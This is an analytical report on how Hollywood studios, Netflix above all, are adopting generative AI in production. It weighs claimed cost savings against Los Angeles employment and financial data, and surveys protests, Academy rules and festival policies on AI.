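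In March 2026, Netflix bought InterPositive, an AI company founded by the actor and director Ben Affleck. The often-quoted price of $600 million was the maximum. Bloomberg's *Netflix to Pay as Much as $600 Million for Ben Affleck’s AI* (2026) reported that Netflix had paid less than that in cash and that the owners would earn more if the company met performance targets. In its accounts for the quarter, Netflix (2026) recorded an acquisition for about $587 million in cash. The accounts do not name the company, which Lazzaro identifies as InterPositive, or show whether any of the $587 million depends on the targets.

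InterPositive had about a dozen employees, so Netflix paid nearly $50 million per employee. That makes sense only if Netflix expects to use the tools on a large part of its output. Its content budget is around $20 billion a year, so it would recover the price by saving about 3% of one year's spending. Netflix (2026) told shareholders in April that content was its largest area of spending and that AI could make that spending "even more impactful".

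Film-makers use the tools to adjust colours, apply effects and reframe shots in footage they have already filmed, according to Bloomberg's *Netflix Acquires Ben Affleck-Founded AI Moviemaking Business* (2026). The tools are not meant to create a film from scratch. In Netflix's *Innovation for Filmmaking, By Filmmakers*, Affleck says they address problems such as missing shots, background replacements and incorrect lighting. His team filmed its own training material on a soundstage and built small models that focus on film-making techniques "rather than performances".

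A tool like this avoids nearly everything the writers and actors bargained over, because it doesn't draft scripts and wasn't designed to copy actors. The team also filmed its own training footage, so it had less need to license existing films. The tool instead affects colourists, effects artists and the crew who would otherwise return for an extra day to film a missing shot.

Affleck dates the idea for this design to 2022, before either strike, so it is doubtful that the strikes pushed him towards it. He attributes the idea to the poor quality of the early AI models, and the design may simply have been what he wanted as a director. The strikes could still have made it more attractive to Netflix, which gained a large AI business that gave the guilds little to object to.

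In the same announcement, Bela Bajaria, then Netflix's chief content officer, said that new tools should not "replace the work of writers, directors, actors, and crews". Her statement goes further than the crew contract, which does not guarantee an editor's job, but an editor cannot enforce it through arbitration. Bajaria lost her position in October 2026, when Netflix replaced its content leadership.

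Netflix has reported little from InterPositive so far, and Ted Sarandos, its co-chief executive, told analysts in July that it was still "early days". Most of the AI tools Netflix offers film-makers come from other companies, Lazzaro reports, and Kumar's staff build custom ones when those are inadequate. Netflix is also setting up INKubator, an AI animation studio for short films and series. Animators have more reason to worry about INKubator than about InterPositive, because a studio designed around AI could use it to do the drawing.

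### Google's stake in A24 and the other studios

Google invested roughly $75 million for a stake in A24, the independent studio behind Everything Everywhere All at Once. That is about an eighth of what Netflix paid for the whole of InterPositive. The deal does not give Google access to A24's library, so it does not allow Google to train its models on A24's films. Google may value the association with A24 more than the films, because its video software could benefit greatly if directors with A24's reputation are seen using it.

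In 2024 Lionsgate agreed to let Runway, an AI video company, train a private model on the studio's films and series. Michael Burns, Lionsgate's vice-chairman, predicted savings of millions of dollars. A year later TheWrap reported that the project had run into difficulties, partly because even a catalogue of about 20,000 titles was too small to train a useful model. Generating a whole scene takes far more material than correcting its lighting, for which Affleck's small dataset may be enough. If TheWrap's account is right, the delay at Lionsgate had technical causes and owed little to protest.

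The AI Studio at Amazon MGM, an internal group, develops tools for film and television production. Amazon executives have presented AI as a way to make more programmes despite the high cost of each one. The second season of House of David, Amazon's biblical drama, contains more than 350 AI-generated shots. A count of shots is more informative than a count of titles, because a title could be counted for a use as minor as a sofa in a designer's sketch. Amazon also approved Punky Duck, the animated series whose director left after death threats, so it has been willing to try AI in animation as well as battle scenes.

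Disney's planned partnership with OpenAI collapsed in March 2026, but an earlier decision is better evidence about the effect of protest. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2025 that Disney had planned to put Dwayne Johnson's face on his cousin's body for some shots in the live-action Moana. Johnson agreed. After about 18 months of negotiations with the AI company involved, Disney was still concerned about data security and whether it would own every part of the finished film, and it left the shots out.

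The other case was Tron: Ares, for which Disney considered an AI-generated character called Bit. According to the Journal, executives heard internally that the company could not risk the bad publicity. This comes close to showing that protest blocked a use of AI, since a studio wanted the character and gave it up for fear of the public reaction. But Bit was only one supporting character in one film, and partly a marketing idea. With Moana, Disney's reasons were mainly legal, and the actor's consent, which the union had fought to require, was easy to get.

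There is much less evidence of how Paramount and Warner Bros. use AI. David Ellison, who took control of Paramount in 2025, wants it to become the most technologically capable company in the business. AI is part of that plan, but the plan does not show how many films use it. Warner Bros. is better known for suing the image generator Midjourney than for using AI on its own films. In February 2026, Warner dropped its agreement to sell its studios to Netflix and agreed to merge with Paramount instead, so Ellison's approach may eventually affect both studios.

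### What producers say they saved

The table lists four claims about savings. The last column matters most because each saving depends on an estimate of how much money or time the work would have taken without AI.

| Production | What AI did | Saving claimed | Who claimed it | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Eternaut (2025) | A collapsing building | 10 times faster | Ted Sarandos of Netflix | Conventional effects tools |
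| The American Experiment (2026) | 17 minutes of enhanced footage | Twice as fast, at half the cost | Ted Sarandos of Netflix | "Previous options" |
| The Gulf of Aden (upcoming in October 2026) | Effects work, with a simpler shoot | About 40% | Kang Yun-sung, the director | A calculation made for financing |
| Bitcoin | Settings for scenes filmed on a stage | $130 million of $200 million | The producer | The producer's own estimate |

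The claim about The Eternaut sounds the most impressive but is the narrowest, because it covers only one sequence. If an effects team finishes a shot of a building in one week instead of ten, the series is released no sooner unless the rest of the production was waiting for that shot. Sarandos also said that the production could not have afforded the sequence by conventional means. By that account, AI made the sequence affordable rather than reducing what the production would otherwise have spent.

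The same problem affects The American Experiment. IBC (2026), a trade publication for broadcasters, quoted Sarandos as saying that AI let the makers expand the series in ways that "wouldn't have been feasible before". He then said the footage had cost half as much as the previous options. Both statements can be true, but if they are, Netflix did not save the other half. Suppose conventional effects for those 17 minutes would have cost $2 million and the AI version cost $1 million. If Netflix would have left the footage out rather than spend $2 million, AI added $1 million to the cost of the series.

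For that money, Netflix got shots that, according to Sarandos, tight budgets and deadlines would otherwise have ruled out. But when he talks about efficiency, he describes AI as replacing more expensive work. Investors can welcome both accounts, but an effects artist would want to know which one applies to the next job, and Netflix has not published figures that would show which.

Sarandos expects Netflix to reinvest any real savings in more programmes, so they may never reduce its total spending, even if every claim is accurate.

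Kang's figure for The Gulf of Aden is more useful in one way, because it covers a whole film. The director told the audience at Busan that the saving came from a simpler, shorter shoot as well as from computer graphics. If that is right, AI reduced the number of days the production needed a crew, and not only the post-production work that Netflix emphasizes. But Kang is an enthusiast for the technology and worked out the 40% while arranging finance, when film-makers have good reason to be optimistic about costs. Kang had also helped produce Run to the West, promoted as Korea's first fully AI-assisted feature. According to The A.V. Club, it failed with both critics and audiences, and lower production costs do little for a film's backers if few people watch it.

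Two better-known directors have used AI, but neither example shows a particular saving. Stocktwits' *Netflix To Reportedly Pay Up To $600M For Ben Affleck’s InterPositive*, citing Bloomberg, reported that David Fincher had already used InterPositive's tools on a forthcoming film with Brad Pitt. That film is the Cliff Booth follow-up to *Once Upon a Time in Hollywood*. Fincher is famous for wanting control over every detail of a shot, so he would be unlikely to choose software that took control away. His use of the tools therefore supports Affleck's claim that directors can use them on their own terms, but it doesn't show whether they reduce costs.

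Steven Soderbergh used AI to generate dreamlike images for a documentary built around the audio of John Lennon's last interview. The saving is hard to estimate because no crew could have filmed those images. Soderbergh might have used drawn animation, old photographs or a black screen instead, and each would have cost a different amount.

### The Bitcoin budget

The largest and most detailed savings claim is for Doug Liman's film Bitcoin. Its producer estimated that it would have cost $200 million to make conventionally and put the actual budget at $70 million. Below-the-line costs, which cover crew, equipment, sets and locations, fell from $130 million to $35 million. The remaining rows in the table are calculated from these figures by subtraction.

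| | Conventional estimate | Budget with AI | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below-the-line costs | $130 million | $35 million | $95 million (73%) |
| Everything else | $70 million | $35 million | $35 million (50%) |
| Total | $200 million | $70 million | $130 million (65%) |

The drop in below-the-line costs is to be expected if the production generated its settings, because a crew that films actors on a stage needs no flights, few sets and no permits to close streets.

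The other $35 million is harder to explain. "Everything else" consists mainly of the writer, director, producers and lead actors, and AI did not replace Liman or the stars. A shorter shoot might have reduced the stars' fees. Productions also usually set aside a percentage of the budget for emergencies, and that reserve shrinks when the rest of the budget does. But the stars may have accepted less money up front because the film was cheaper and more unusual, a saving that a producer could have negotiated without AI. If that category had cost the full $70 million, the film would have cost $105 million, which is still a large reduction.

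The $200 million figure is more doubtful still. The producer may have estimated it honestly, but it may be the wrong comparison, because nobody made that version of the film and it is far from clear that anybody would have paid for it. Studios often respond to a $200 million budget by asking for a cheaper script. The writer cuts a few countries, the producers find a location with a tax rebate, and the film goes ahead for much less. Bitcoin saved $50 million, or about 42%, compared with a conventional version at $120 million, and 30% compared with one at $100 million.

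The saving's effect on the crew also depends on whether the film would have been made without AI. If it would have gone ahead at $200 million, crew, suppliers and location owners lost $95 million. If it would not have been made, they gained $35 million. A below-the-line worker who opposes AI and a producer who promotes it can therefore both cite the same budget to support their views.

### What the claims can show

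The people making these claims all had a financial interest in them. Sarandos was speaking to analysts on a day when Netflix's share price fell by as much as 9% after hours, amid slowing growth, according to Gerut. He had an obvious reason to tell them that AI could get more out of each dollar of the content budget. Kang was raising money for a film. Producers whose AI sequences went over budget have no similar reason to announce it, so the public examples are likely to be the successes.

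The costs may also be incomplete. When Kumar's engineers build a special tool for one film, their salaries might come out of that film's budget or Netflix's technology budget. If they come out of the technology budget, a sequence could appear to cost half as much because another department paid for part of it. The same question applies on a larger scale to the $587 million for InterPositive. Sarandos did not explain what the comparison for The American Experiment included.

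Companies have the opposite incentive with audiences, because many viewers dislike AI in films. A company benefits from publicizing its total of AI-assisted titles without naming them, since viewers cannot easily boycott series they don't know used AI. Netflix's letter named three of its roughly 300 such titles, and Lee gave no list at Busan.

Reported savings are probably exaggerated, because almost everyone who reports them benefits from a large number. The spread of AI could be overstated or understated. A broad definition of AI use makes Netflix look advanced, but its count will miss some titles if freelance designers use chatbots without telling the company, as they may.

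Studios could collect better evidence without much difficulty. A studio could ask two conventional effects companies to bid for a sequence before making it with AI, then publish the bids next to the final cost, including failed attempts and engineers' time. It could also compare two seasons of the same series, one made before it adopted AI and one after, with a similar cast and number of episodes. Studios may well do this privately, but they have little reason to share the results with unions that will bargain over the technology in 2030.

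Executives, however, only have to believe that AI will save money to adopt it, even if it has not done so yet. Netflix spent $587 million on a company with a dozen employees before it had results to show investors. The purchase is very good evidence that Netflix expects AI to save money, though poor evidence that it does. When a protest made AI somewhat more embarrassing to use, or added an actor's daily fee to the bill, executives weighed that against the savings they expected.

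### The rules Netflix set for its partners

Netflix has also set limits on AI use that no union negotiated. In August 2025 it published AI guidance for the companies that make its films and series, a month after Sarandos disclosed the AI footage in The Eternaut. Forrester, a consultancy, noted that the disclosure had caused some concern. The timing suggests that Netflix wanted to reassure people, though it would have needed some rules anyway as its partners started to use AI.

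The guidance sets five conditions:

1. The output does not copy identifiable features of material that the production does not own.
2. The AI tool does not store the production's material, reuse it or train on it.
3. Where possible, the tool runs in a secure business environment.
4. The generated material is temporary and will not appear in the finished work.
5. Nobody uses AI to replace performances or union-covered work without consent.

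A producer who meets all five may only need to tell a contact at Netflix. Anyone who does not, or is unsure, has to ask first and may need written approval. For example, a generated poster in the background may be fine, but the producer should ask first if the poster matters to the plot. Making an actor look younger always requires a review.

The collapsing building in The Eternaut would fail the fourth condition, and so would the battles and crowds that Netflix described to shareholders. Netflix approves such uses, so failing the condition must lead to a review rather than a ban. Netflix should therefore have records of which productions asked to put AI in the finished picture. It could probably publish a more informative number than 300 by separating those titles from those that used AI only for things like sofas.

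Most of the conditions protect Netflix. A studio wants to own what it releases and keep its unreleased scripts out of other companies' chatbots. NBCUniversal's approval rule reflects similar caution. Such rules may keep some AI off the screen, but protest probably had little to do with them or with the studios' contractual right to refuse AI.

The consent condition comes closest to what the unions demanded. In the United States, it largely repeats what Netflix already owes actors under their contract. It could matter more abroad, since Netflix addressed the guidance to its production partners generally and the American contracts do not cover most foreign casts. In Britain, the actors' union Equity has since won its first collective AI protections for film and television performers, IBC reports. Actors in countries without such an agreement have to rely on Netflix to enforce its own guidance,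 which it can change at any time.

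## Production, employment and financial figures: the pressure to cut costs

Executives weighing protests against the expected savings from AI had to consider how badly they needed those savings. Filming in Los Angeles has fallen by almost half since 2022, and about a third of film jobs there have gone. Most of that slump came before studios put generative AI on screen. It is better evidence of hardship among film workers than among studios, though people who think studios were desperate usually cite it. Netflix, which reports the widest use of AI, is highly profitable and spends more on programmes every year.

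### The slump in Los Angeles

FilmLA, the film office for the city and county of Los Angeles, counts shoot days, each of which is one crew's permission to film at one or more locations within 24 hours. The total fell from 36,792 in 2022 (Washington Times, 2026) to 19,694 in 2025 (FilmLA, *Rising California Film & TV Tax Credit Productions Signal Growing Industry Momentum*, 2026).

Los Angeles had 7% fewer shoot days in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same months of 2025. FilmLA's *Encouraging Signs for LA Area Filming* (2026) reported 5,121 in the first quarter. TheWrap's *Los Angeles On-Location Production Sinks 12% Despite New Tax Credits* (2026) reported 4,711 in the second, and Fuster's *Los Angeles On-Location Filming Drops Again by 4.8% in Q3* (2026) reported 4,171 in the third.

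Reality television accounts for much of this year's fall. In the first quarter it had 506 fewer shoot days than a year earlier, while all other types of production combined gained 332. AI is an unlikely cause, because people watch reality shows to see real people. Broadcasters and streaming services are launching fewer of them. FilmLA cites research showing that premieres of unscripted series in the United States have dropped by a third since 2022.

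Location counts leave out soundstages, where crews film most television comedies. FilmLA (2026) surveyed 17 studio operators that control about three quarters of the certified stage space in Los Angeles. Their stages were 96% occupied in 2016, 90% in 2022 and 62% in the first half of 2025.

If AI-generated backgrounds were replacing location shoots, stages should have become busier, because actors would still perform there, as they did for the film Bitcoin. Virtual production, in which actors perform in front of digital settings, grew from 81 stage shoot days in 2022 to 264 in 2024. But one-hour and half-hour series lost more than 2,800 days over the same period.

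The table also gives the number of scripted releases filmed in Los Angeles, from TheWrap's *Scripted Los Angeles Film and TV Production Dropped 14% in 2024*, and the number of film and sound recording jobs in the county, from FRED's federal data series *All Employees*.

| Los Angeles | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shoot days on location | 36,792 | – | 23,480 | 19,694 |
| Average stage occupancy | 90% | 69% | 63% | 62% (first half) |
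| Scripted releases | 228 | 183 | 157 | – |
| Film and sound-recording jobs | 149,900 | 109,800 | 109,600 | 101,100 |

More than four fifths of the job losses and three quarters of the fall in stage occupancy came between 2022 and 2023, well before Netflix's first AI footage in 2025.

U.S. employment in film and video production began falling before the 2023 strikes, though the strikes are an obvious cause of that year's losses. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Picture this* (2026), employment peaked at 289,100 in October 2022 and stood at a preliminary 185,200 in February 2026. More than a third of that drop had happened by April 2023, the month before the writers walked out and five months after ChatGPT's release.

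Employment partly recovered after the strikes, reaching 232,800 in February 2024, then fell by 47,600 over the next two years. These later losses are the ones to examine for evidence that AI has replaced film workers in large numbers.

More recent figures are available only for a broader category that includes cinemas and sound recording. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Motion Picture and Sound Recording Industries* puts employment at a preliminary 328,400 in October 2026, almost the same as in July. Over those three months the unemployment rate rose from 7.9% to 19.3%. The two figures come from different surveys, and such a sudden jump while payrolls held steady is too uncertain to support a conclusion without another month or two of data.

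### Less work, or work elsewhere

Los Angeles can lose work because companies make fewer films and series, or because they make them somewhere else. SHOOTonline's *Scripted Content Shot In Los Angeles Has Declined, According To FilmLA Study* (2025) reports that FilmLA counted 857 scripted releases in 2024, including those filmed outside Los Angeles. The city's share was 18.3%, down from 21.9% in 2022. If it had kept its 2022 share, it would have had about 188 releases in 2024 instead of 157. By this rough estimate, Los Angeles lost about 40 releases over those two years because companies released less overall and about 31 because they filmed elsewhere, for a total of 71.

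ProdPro's *2025 TV & Film Outlook Report* found that American spending on productions with budgets of at least $40 million was 26% lower in 2024 than in 2022, a drop of about $5.1 billion. Spending in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand rose by less than half a billion dollars in total, so those countries did not absorb most of the money that left American production. Their share of spending still grew because the total shrank.

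Otis College's *Creative Disruption* (2026), a study of AI and California's creative industries, made its own split for the state's creative jobs. *LA Film Industry Faces Crisis* (Hall, 2026) reported on a county study that made one for cinema films.

| What fell | Total fall | Because of less work overall | Because of share lost to other places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted releases filmed in Los Angeles, 2022–2024 | 71 | About 40 | About 31 |
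| US spending on large productions, 2022–2024 | $5.1 billion | About $2.8 billion | About $2.3 billion |
| Creative jobs in California, late 2022–2025 | 114,000 | 57,000 | 57,000 |
| Cinema films made in Los Angeles County, 2019–2025 | 52% | Under a quarter | Over three quarters |

The first three rows all show a nearly even split. This is partly coincidence, because they compare different places and the creative jobs include fashion and architecture. The county's figure for cinema films is very different, but it covers only one kind of production and starts in 2019, before the streaming boom peaked.

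The size of the decline in Los Angeles production depends on the starting year. American companies made 260 streaming series in 2019, 539 in 2022 and 414 in 2025, while Los Angeles County's share fell from 34.6% to 23.6% between 2019 and 2025. If that share refers to the same series, the county made about 90 in 2019 and 98 in 2025. A camera operator who entered the business in 2021 has seen a collapse, but part of it was the end of a boom in which, according to Otis College, streaming companies raced to produce programmes whose costs subscriptions did not cover.

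Studios can also cut costs by moving a shoot, and a studio that gets a tax credit in another state or country has less need to save money with AI. Tax credits seem to bring back some of the lost work, though they would do much less for work that software had replaced. California raised the annual cap on its film tax credits from $330 million to $750 million in 2025. Fuster reports that subsidized productions accounted for 40% of scripted location filming in Los Angeles in the third quarter of 2026, twice the share of a year earlier. Location days for television comedies rose from 79 to 193.

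### Evidence that AI replaced workers

None of these splits counts AI separately. If AI let crews finish a series sooner, shoot days per production would fall, but there was little sign of that up to 2024. On the stages in FilmLA's survey, half-hour series averaged ten shoot days in both 2022 and 2024. The average for one-hour series fell from 24 to 20, but it had also been 20 in 2019. The same figures for 2026 would be a much better test, because studios have used far more AI since 2024.

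Otis College concluded that AI was not responsible for California's lost creative jobs. It found that the occupations most exposed to AI had grown faster than the rest of the economy. Writers and artists had gained jobs since ChatGPT's release, while actors and dancers had lost them. The researchers interviewed more than 20 creative professionals, and none said that AI had replaced an entire role.

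The study's comparison of occupations is weaker for film than it looks. One of its three measures of exposure to AI rates jobs by the tasks that language models could automate, and another dates from 2021. Video generators can fill a stadium with extras, yet acting seems safe by such measures. The study therefore treats the loss of acting jobs as evidence that AI was not the cause, although AI could in principle have caused some of those losses.

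Support workers present a similar problem, because a generated location can take work away from drivers and caterers without affecting the writer. In a companion report, Otis College (2026) found that the number of creative professionals in California grew by 2.1% in 2025, while the creative industries as a whole lost 2.9% of their jobs, with support workers hit harder. AI-generated locations would produce that pattern, but so would a fall in filming. The fall in filming is much more likely to be the cause, because few known productions have replaced locations as extensively as Bitcoin did.

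Sony Pictures helped fund the Otis reports and has an interest in their conclusion, but the employment data come from federal records, and the timing of the job losses supports that conclusion. Makridis's *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing* likewise describes a study that found little evidence so far that generative AI has broadly reduced artists' earnings.

The best evidence of replacement is limited and comes from the same Otis interviews. One video editor said, "We don't have a budget for an assistant editor anymore." The employer had recommended AI tools instead. The employer might have cut the budget anyway and used the tools as an excuse, but early replacement would look like this. It would also be easy to miss in employment statistics, because a company that never hires an assistant has no layoff to report. Another editor hid the use of AI for fear of seeming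 expendable.

AI can also create work. The owner of an effects company said that a prominent television production used 15 artists to fix the AI's output, and that their cost cancelled out the savings.

In Census Bureau figures that Otis College reproduces, 43% of film and sound-recording companies had used AI, compared with about 20% of all American companies. These figures count use in any business function, and several production studios told the researchers that they used AI mainly for tasks such as email and billing.

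Two other figures do not show that AI replaced workers. People Matters' *Layoffs hit Hollywood* (2026) links AI to the loss of 6,700 film and sound-recording jobs in Los Angeles County in the year to May 2026. The county had already lost 40,100 such jobs between 2022 and 2023, so the later loss hardly needs a new explanation. Federal productivity data show that the industry's labour input fell by 14.8% in 2023 while output rose by 3.7%, but strikes stopped people working for much of that year and companies kept selling films and series they had already made.

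Some film workers may well have lost their jobs because of AI in 2025 and 2026, but there is no good evidence that AI caused much of the slump.

### Netflix and Skydance

The slump could still have led the studios to adopt AI if it meant they were short of money. We have to look at their accounts to know whether they were, because a studio that moves a series from Burbank to Britain hurts workers in Burbank but may improve its own finances.

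Gerut reports that Netflix spent $16.2 billion on content in 2024 and $17.1 billion in 2025, and could spend up to $20 billion in 2026. The company's own forecast of a 10% increase implies about $18.8 billion, so $20 billion is best treated as an upper limit. Its operating margin, the share of revenue left after operating costs, was 33.4% in the second quarter of 2026. In the same quarter it spent $4.7 billion buying back its own shares, eight times what it had paid for InterPositive.

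Netflix's investors were still unhappy because its growth was slowing. Revenue grew by 16% in the first quarter and 13% in the second, and the company forecast 12% for the third. That puts some pressure on executives, but the company isn't in financial distress.

Skydance is in a much harder position. The company, which already owned Paramount, completed its purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery on 6 October 2026. *Can Skydance Escape Its $80 Billion Debt Burden?* (Manfredi, 2026) puts the company's net debt at nearly $80 billion. Skydance wants to reduce this to three times its annual earnings before interest, tax and similar items by 2029. If those earnings reach $12 billion, the minimum in its plan, it would have to cut the debt to about $36 billion. Experts who spoke to Manfredi doubted that it could meet its targets without more cost cuts, new equity or asset sales.

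Skydance is looking for at least $6 billion in annual savings within three years, according to *Skydance Targets $6 Billion in Synergies as Merger Job Risks Emerge* (EconoTimes, 2026). AI could contribute, but a merger offers easier savings first, because the combined company can cut duplicate departments such as legal. Hall reports an estimate that about 2,495 jobs in Greater Los Angeles are at potential risk, mostly in areas such as corporate work, technology and real estate. EconoTimes cites a county estimate of about 4,500 local film and television jobs, which the county stresses is not a forecast of layoffs. The founder of RedBird, the company's biggest backer, has said that most of the savings will not come from jobs (Cheng, 2026, *RedBird Founder Says Majority of Paramount-WBD Merger Cost Savings Won’t Come From Jobs*).

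Skydance also plans to invest more than $30 billion a year in content, so despite its debt, it does not intend to solve its financial problems by producing very little.

The company with a 33.4% margin reported the widest use of AI, which suggests that financial distress was not the main reason for adopting it. If it were, Skydance should be the heaviest user, or Paramount and Warner should have been before they merged.

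This weakens the case that financial distress drove AI adoption, but doesn't disprove it. Netflix's count of AI-assisted titles may reflect its size more than its enthusiasm for AI, and Skydance may use more AI than outsiders know. Having money can also make adoption easier, since a company with spare cash can buy a business like InterPositive more easily than one with $80 billion of debt.

### Box-office revenue

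Cinema revenue is further evidence against general distress in the industry. Linehan (2026) pointed out in August, in *Of course Hollywood is dying. It’s been dying for nearly 80 years*, that box-office revenues were at record levels even as people cited AI as the latest threat to Hollywood's survival.

Cinemas can have a record year without the American studios having one. *Asia drives global box office growth while European films hold strong locally* (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026) reports that Asia drove the growth in global box office in 2025, while attendance fell in Europe and the American share of European admissions was comparatively low, at 62%. Revenue can also rise because tickets cost more. Netflix, the company with the most reported AI use, earns most of its money from subscriptions, so box office figures are a poor guide to its finances.

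Still, the box office can be strong even when cinema production in Los Angeles County halves, because studios earn money from a hit wherever they filmed it.

### Why a profitable company would want AI

The motive for using AI that best fits Netflix is a wish to make more for the same money, since the company is increasing its content budget and expects to reinvest any savings. A company in distress would probably cut its content budget and use AI to limit the damage.

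Slower growth makes AI more attractive. Netflix is aiming for a margin of 31.5% for 2026. If revenue grows by 12% a year and the margin stays the same, total costs can grow by only 12%. Executives who want the quantity or quality of programmes to grow faster than that need each dollar to buy more, and AI is one way to try to achieve this.

Competition from YouTube and TikTok helps explain why Netflix would want more programmes. Bob Lang, a market analyst Gerut quoted, argued that Netflix now competes with everything people do on their phones, and that its programmes must be compelling enough to hold their full attention. Without such rivals, the company could keep more of the savings as profit.

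But competition has also led Netflix into live programming, which it expects to take 5% of its content spending this year and which people don't watch for generated footage. Lang's comment is one outsider's view of the market and doesn't show why Netflix executives bought InterPositive.

Financial distress may matter more among the companies that work for the studios. Netflix says it leaves the choice of tools to its production partners, some of which are probably much poorer than Netflix. Hall reports that the number of film and television businesses in Los Angeles County fell by 17.2% between 2021 and 2025. A small effects house competing for fewer jobs has a strong reason to use AI if AI lets it bid lower, even when the client could afford to pay more. The slump may therefore have contributed to adoption through suppliers' finances, though nobody seems to have measured by how much.

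If distress among suppliers is the main cause of AI adoption, adoption should slow as work returns to Los Angeles. But if studios mainly want to make more programmes with each dollar, a recovery would give them more money to spend on AI, and unions that had waited for better times to resist it would find studios at least as interested in using it.

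## Protest outside bargaining: campaigns, awards rules, law and audience opinion

With few exceptions, the guilds have given up the right to strike over AI until 2030. Opponents of AI can still shame a company, withhold a prize, lobby for a law or stay away from a film. They have had some success, mostly in protecting actors' likenesses and the human authorship of scripts. Studios showed little sign of rushing to replace either, so many of the new rules required little change from them.

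### Outrage, open letters and a register

The loudest outcry was over Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated character. Particle6, the company behind it, offered the character to film-makers and advertisers for a fraction of what a human actor would cost, according to *Films will need AI labels, warns Cannes boss* (McTaggart, 2026). SAG-AFTRA responded in September 2025 that Tilly was not an actor and that the software behind it had been trained on performers' work without permission.

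The outcry may not have lost Tilly any studio roles, since synthetic performers were still hypothetical for the studios. But it made Tilly famous and gave the actors' union a widely recognized example when it proposed the "Tilly tax".

Google's investment in A24 also provoked anger, but there is no sign that the anger changed the deal. The terms already kept A24's library away from Google, so protesters could not win that concession.

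Other campaigns targeted AI companies more than studios. Brăteanu reports in *The Cannes Film Festival will not allow artificial intelligence to influence cinematography* that 4,000 French actors and film-makers denounced abuses by generative AI programs in February 2026. Scarlett Johansson and Cate Blanchett were among 800 creative professionals and bands who joined "Stealing Isn't Innovation", which accuses technology firms of using their work without permission.

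The studios can be allies of the writers' guild on AI training. The guild urged them to "come off the sidelines," as Henerson recounts. Disney and Universal sued Midjourney in June 2025, three months before Warner did. The guild can count these lawsuits as progress, though the studios had their own characters to protect.

A studio can fully agree with a campaign against unlicensed AI training and still use AI trained on licensed material. Scott Mann, whose company Flawless sells AI tools for post-production, told Newsday (2026) that unlicensed generative AI is bad. If the campaigners won completely, AI tools would probably cost more, and studios with large film libraries might gain an advantage over start-ups without them.

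Blanchett also co-founded RSL Media, a non-profit that lets people register what AI companies may do with their identities. RSL Media's *Actor and Producer Cate Blanchett and EU Parliament Member Eva Maydell Launch* (2026) announced the opening of its Human Consent Registry on 23 June. Фильм Про's *Голливуд перестаёт бояться ИИ*, a Russian summary of a Variety feature, calls the non-profit the Human Consent Foundation, but the non-profit's own releases use the name RSL Media.

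The register is free, and Gizmodo's *Cate Blanchett Launches ‘Human Consent Registry’ to Help Protect Your Likeness* reports that it is open to people in the United States and the European Union. Each person chooses one of three settings for their name, image, voice, movement and other attributes: allowed, allowed with terms, or prohibited. The Nelson Meers Foundation says settings for creative work, characters and trademarks will follow.

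An entry in the register is only a declaration, so it has no effect on an AI company that doesn't look it up, unless a law or a court gives it weight. It could still help an actor in a lawsuit, because the company would find it harder to claim it didn't know the actor objected. The actors' contract already requires consent for most uses of a replica on studio films, so the register matters more to people outside the union.

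Two of the three settings permit AI use, so the register could also help AI companies find willing performers. That may be why it has such varied support. RSL Media (2026) lists George Clooney and Meryl Streep among its backers, along with Creative Artists Agency, which negotiates likeness deals, and Steven Soderbergh, who uses generative AI in his films.

The producer Kathleen Kennedy took a similar approach. Rushfield (2026) reported in *First Look* in August that Kennedy had quietly convened Oscar winners, actors, studio executives and people from Silicon Valley to discuss AI. The group's first public framework favours AI that humans control. Rushfield took part in the talks, so this is an insider's account.

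### The Academy's rules

On 1 May 2026 the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences announced its rules for the next Oscars, which cover films released in 2026. The Academy's *AWARDS RULES AND CAMPAIGN PROMOTIONAL REGULATIONS APPROVED FOR 99TH OSCARS®* (2026) limits the acting awards to credited roles "demonstrably performed by humans with their consent". Screenplays must be "human-authored". The Academy may ask for more information about how a film used generative AI.

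Under the announced wording of these rules, an AI-generated role is ineligible for an acting award, but the film isn't excluded from other categories. Some accounts make the rules sound stricter, including one from the ADM+S Centre, an Australian research centre, which says that films with AI-generated actors are now ineligible. A film with a synthetic villain could apparently still win Best Picture, and an AI-generated battle could help it win for visual effects. The Academy also said that AI tools "neither help nor harm the chance of a nomination", according to Newsday.

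The rule has already affected one performance. An AI recreation of Val Kilmer, who died in 2025, appears in *As Deep as the Grave* with his estate's consent. The Nightly's *Hollywood celebrities such as Ben Affleck and James Cameron* reports that the role cannot win an Oscar. The estate's consent doesn't make the role eligible, because Kilmer did not give the performance.

The screenplay rule is harder to apply. If a studio generates a draft with AI and a writer revises it heavily, the writers' contract treats that writer as the first writer for pay and credit. The Academy could still ask whether a human wrote the screenplay, and the announcement doesn't define how much of the script must be human work. A careful studio might avoid AI drafts for any film it hopes to enter.

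The Academy had earlier told voters to consider how far a human was at the heart of the creative work, but it did not require disclosure of AI use, according to ArcaMax. The new rules let the Academy ask questions, but the announcement includes no general requirement to disclose information without being asked.

The ADM+S Centre traces the change to controversies in the 2025 awards season, including the use of AI to alter voices in *The Brutalist*. Protest therefore probably contributed to a formal rule. The rule gives producers of prestige dramas a good reason to cast human actors in leading roles, which they were likely to do anyway, but no reason to avoid AI in sets, crowds or editing.

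### Cannes, Urbanworld and Tribeca

Several reports in spring 2026, including Booth's *Cannes AI film festival raises eyebrows* (2026) and one by McTaggart, said the Cannes festival had banned AI from the competition for its top prize, the Palme d'Or. The festival's published rules, *Feature Films in Official Selection*, cover matters such as earlier screenings, French cinema release and subtitles, but have no clause on AI. Newsday reported during the festival that Cannes had no rule against AI in its selection for now.

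The reports of a ban may come from a speech on 9 April, in which the festival's president, Iris Knobloch, said that AI could imitate but never feel, and that Cannes refused to let it dictate the industry's norms. Thierry Frémaux, the festival's director, was more relaxed. He had said in *Cannes Chief Thierry Frémaux on Hollywood Cutbacks, Festival Politics and Industry Upheaval* (Keslassy, 2026) that AI would become normal like earlier technologies, though he sided with writers and actors who feared its misuse. In May he said the festival would have watched an entirely AI-made film if someone had submitted one.

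Cannes can reject any film without giving a reason, so it could keep AI out without a written rule. But it signed a multiyear partnership with Meta and screened Soderbergh's John Lennon documentary, which used Meta's AI tools. The AI cartoon *Critterz* missed its planned Cannes debut because OpenAI had shut down the video tool its makers relied on, according to Bloomberg's *AI Film ‘Critterz’ Looks for Tech Partner After OpenAI* (2026).

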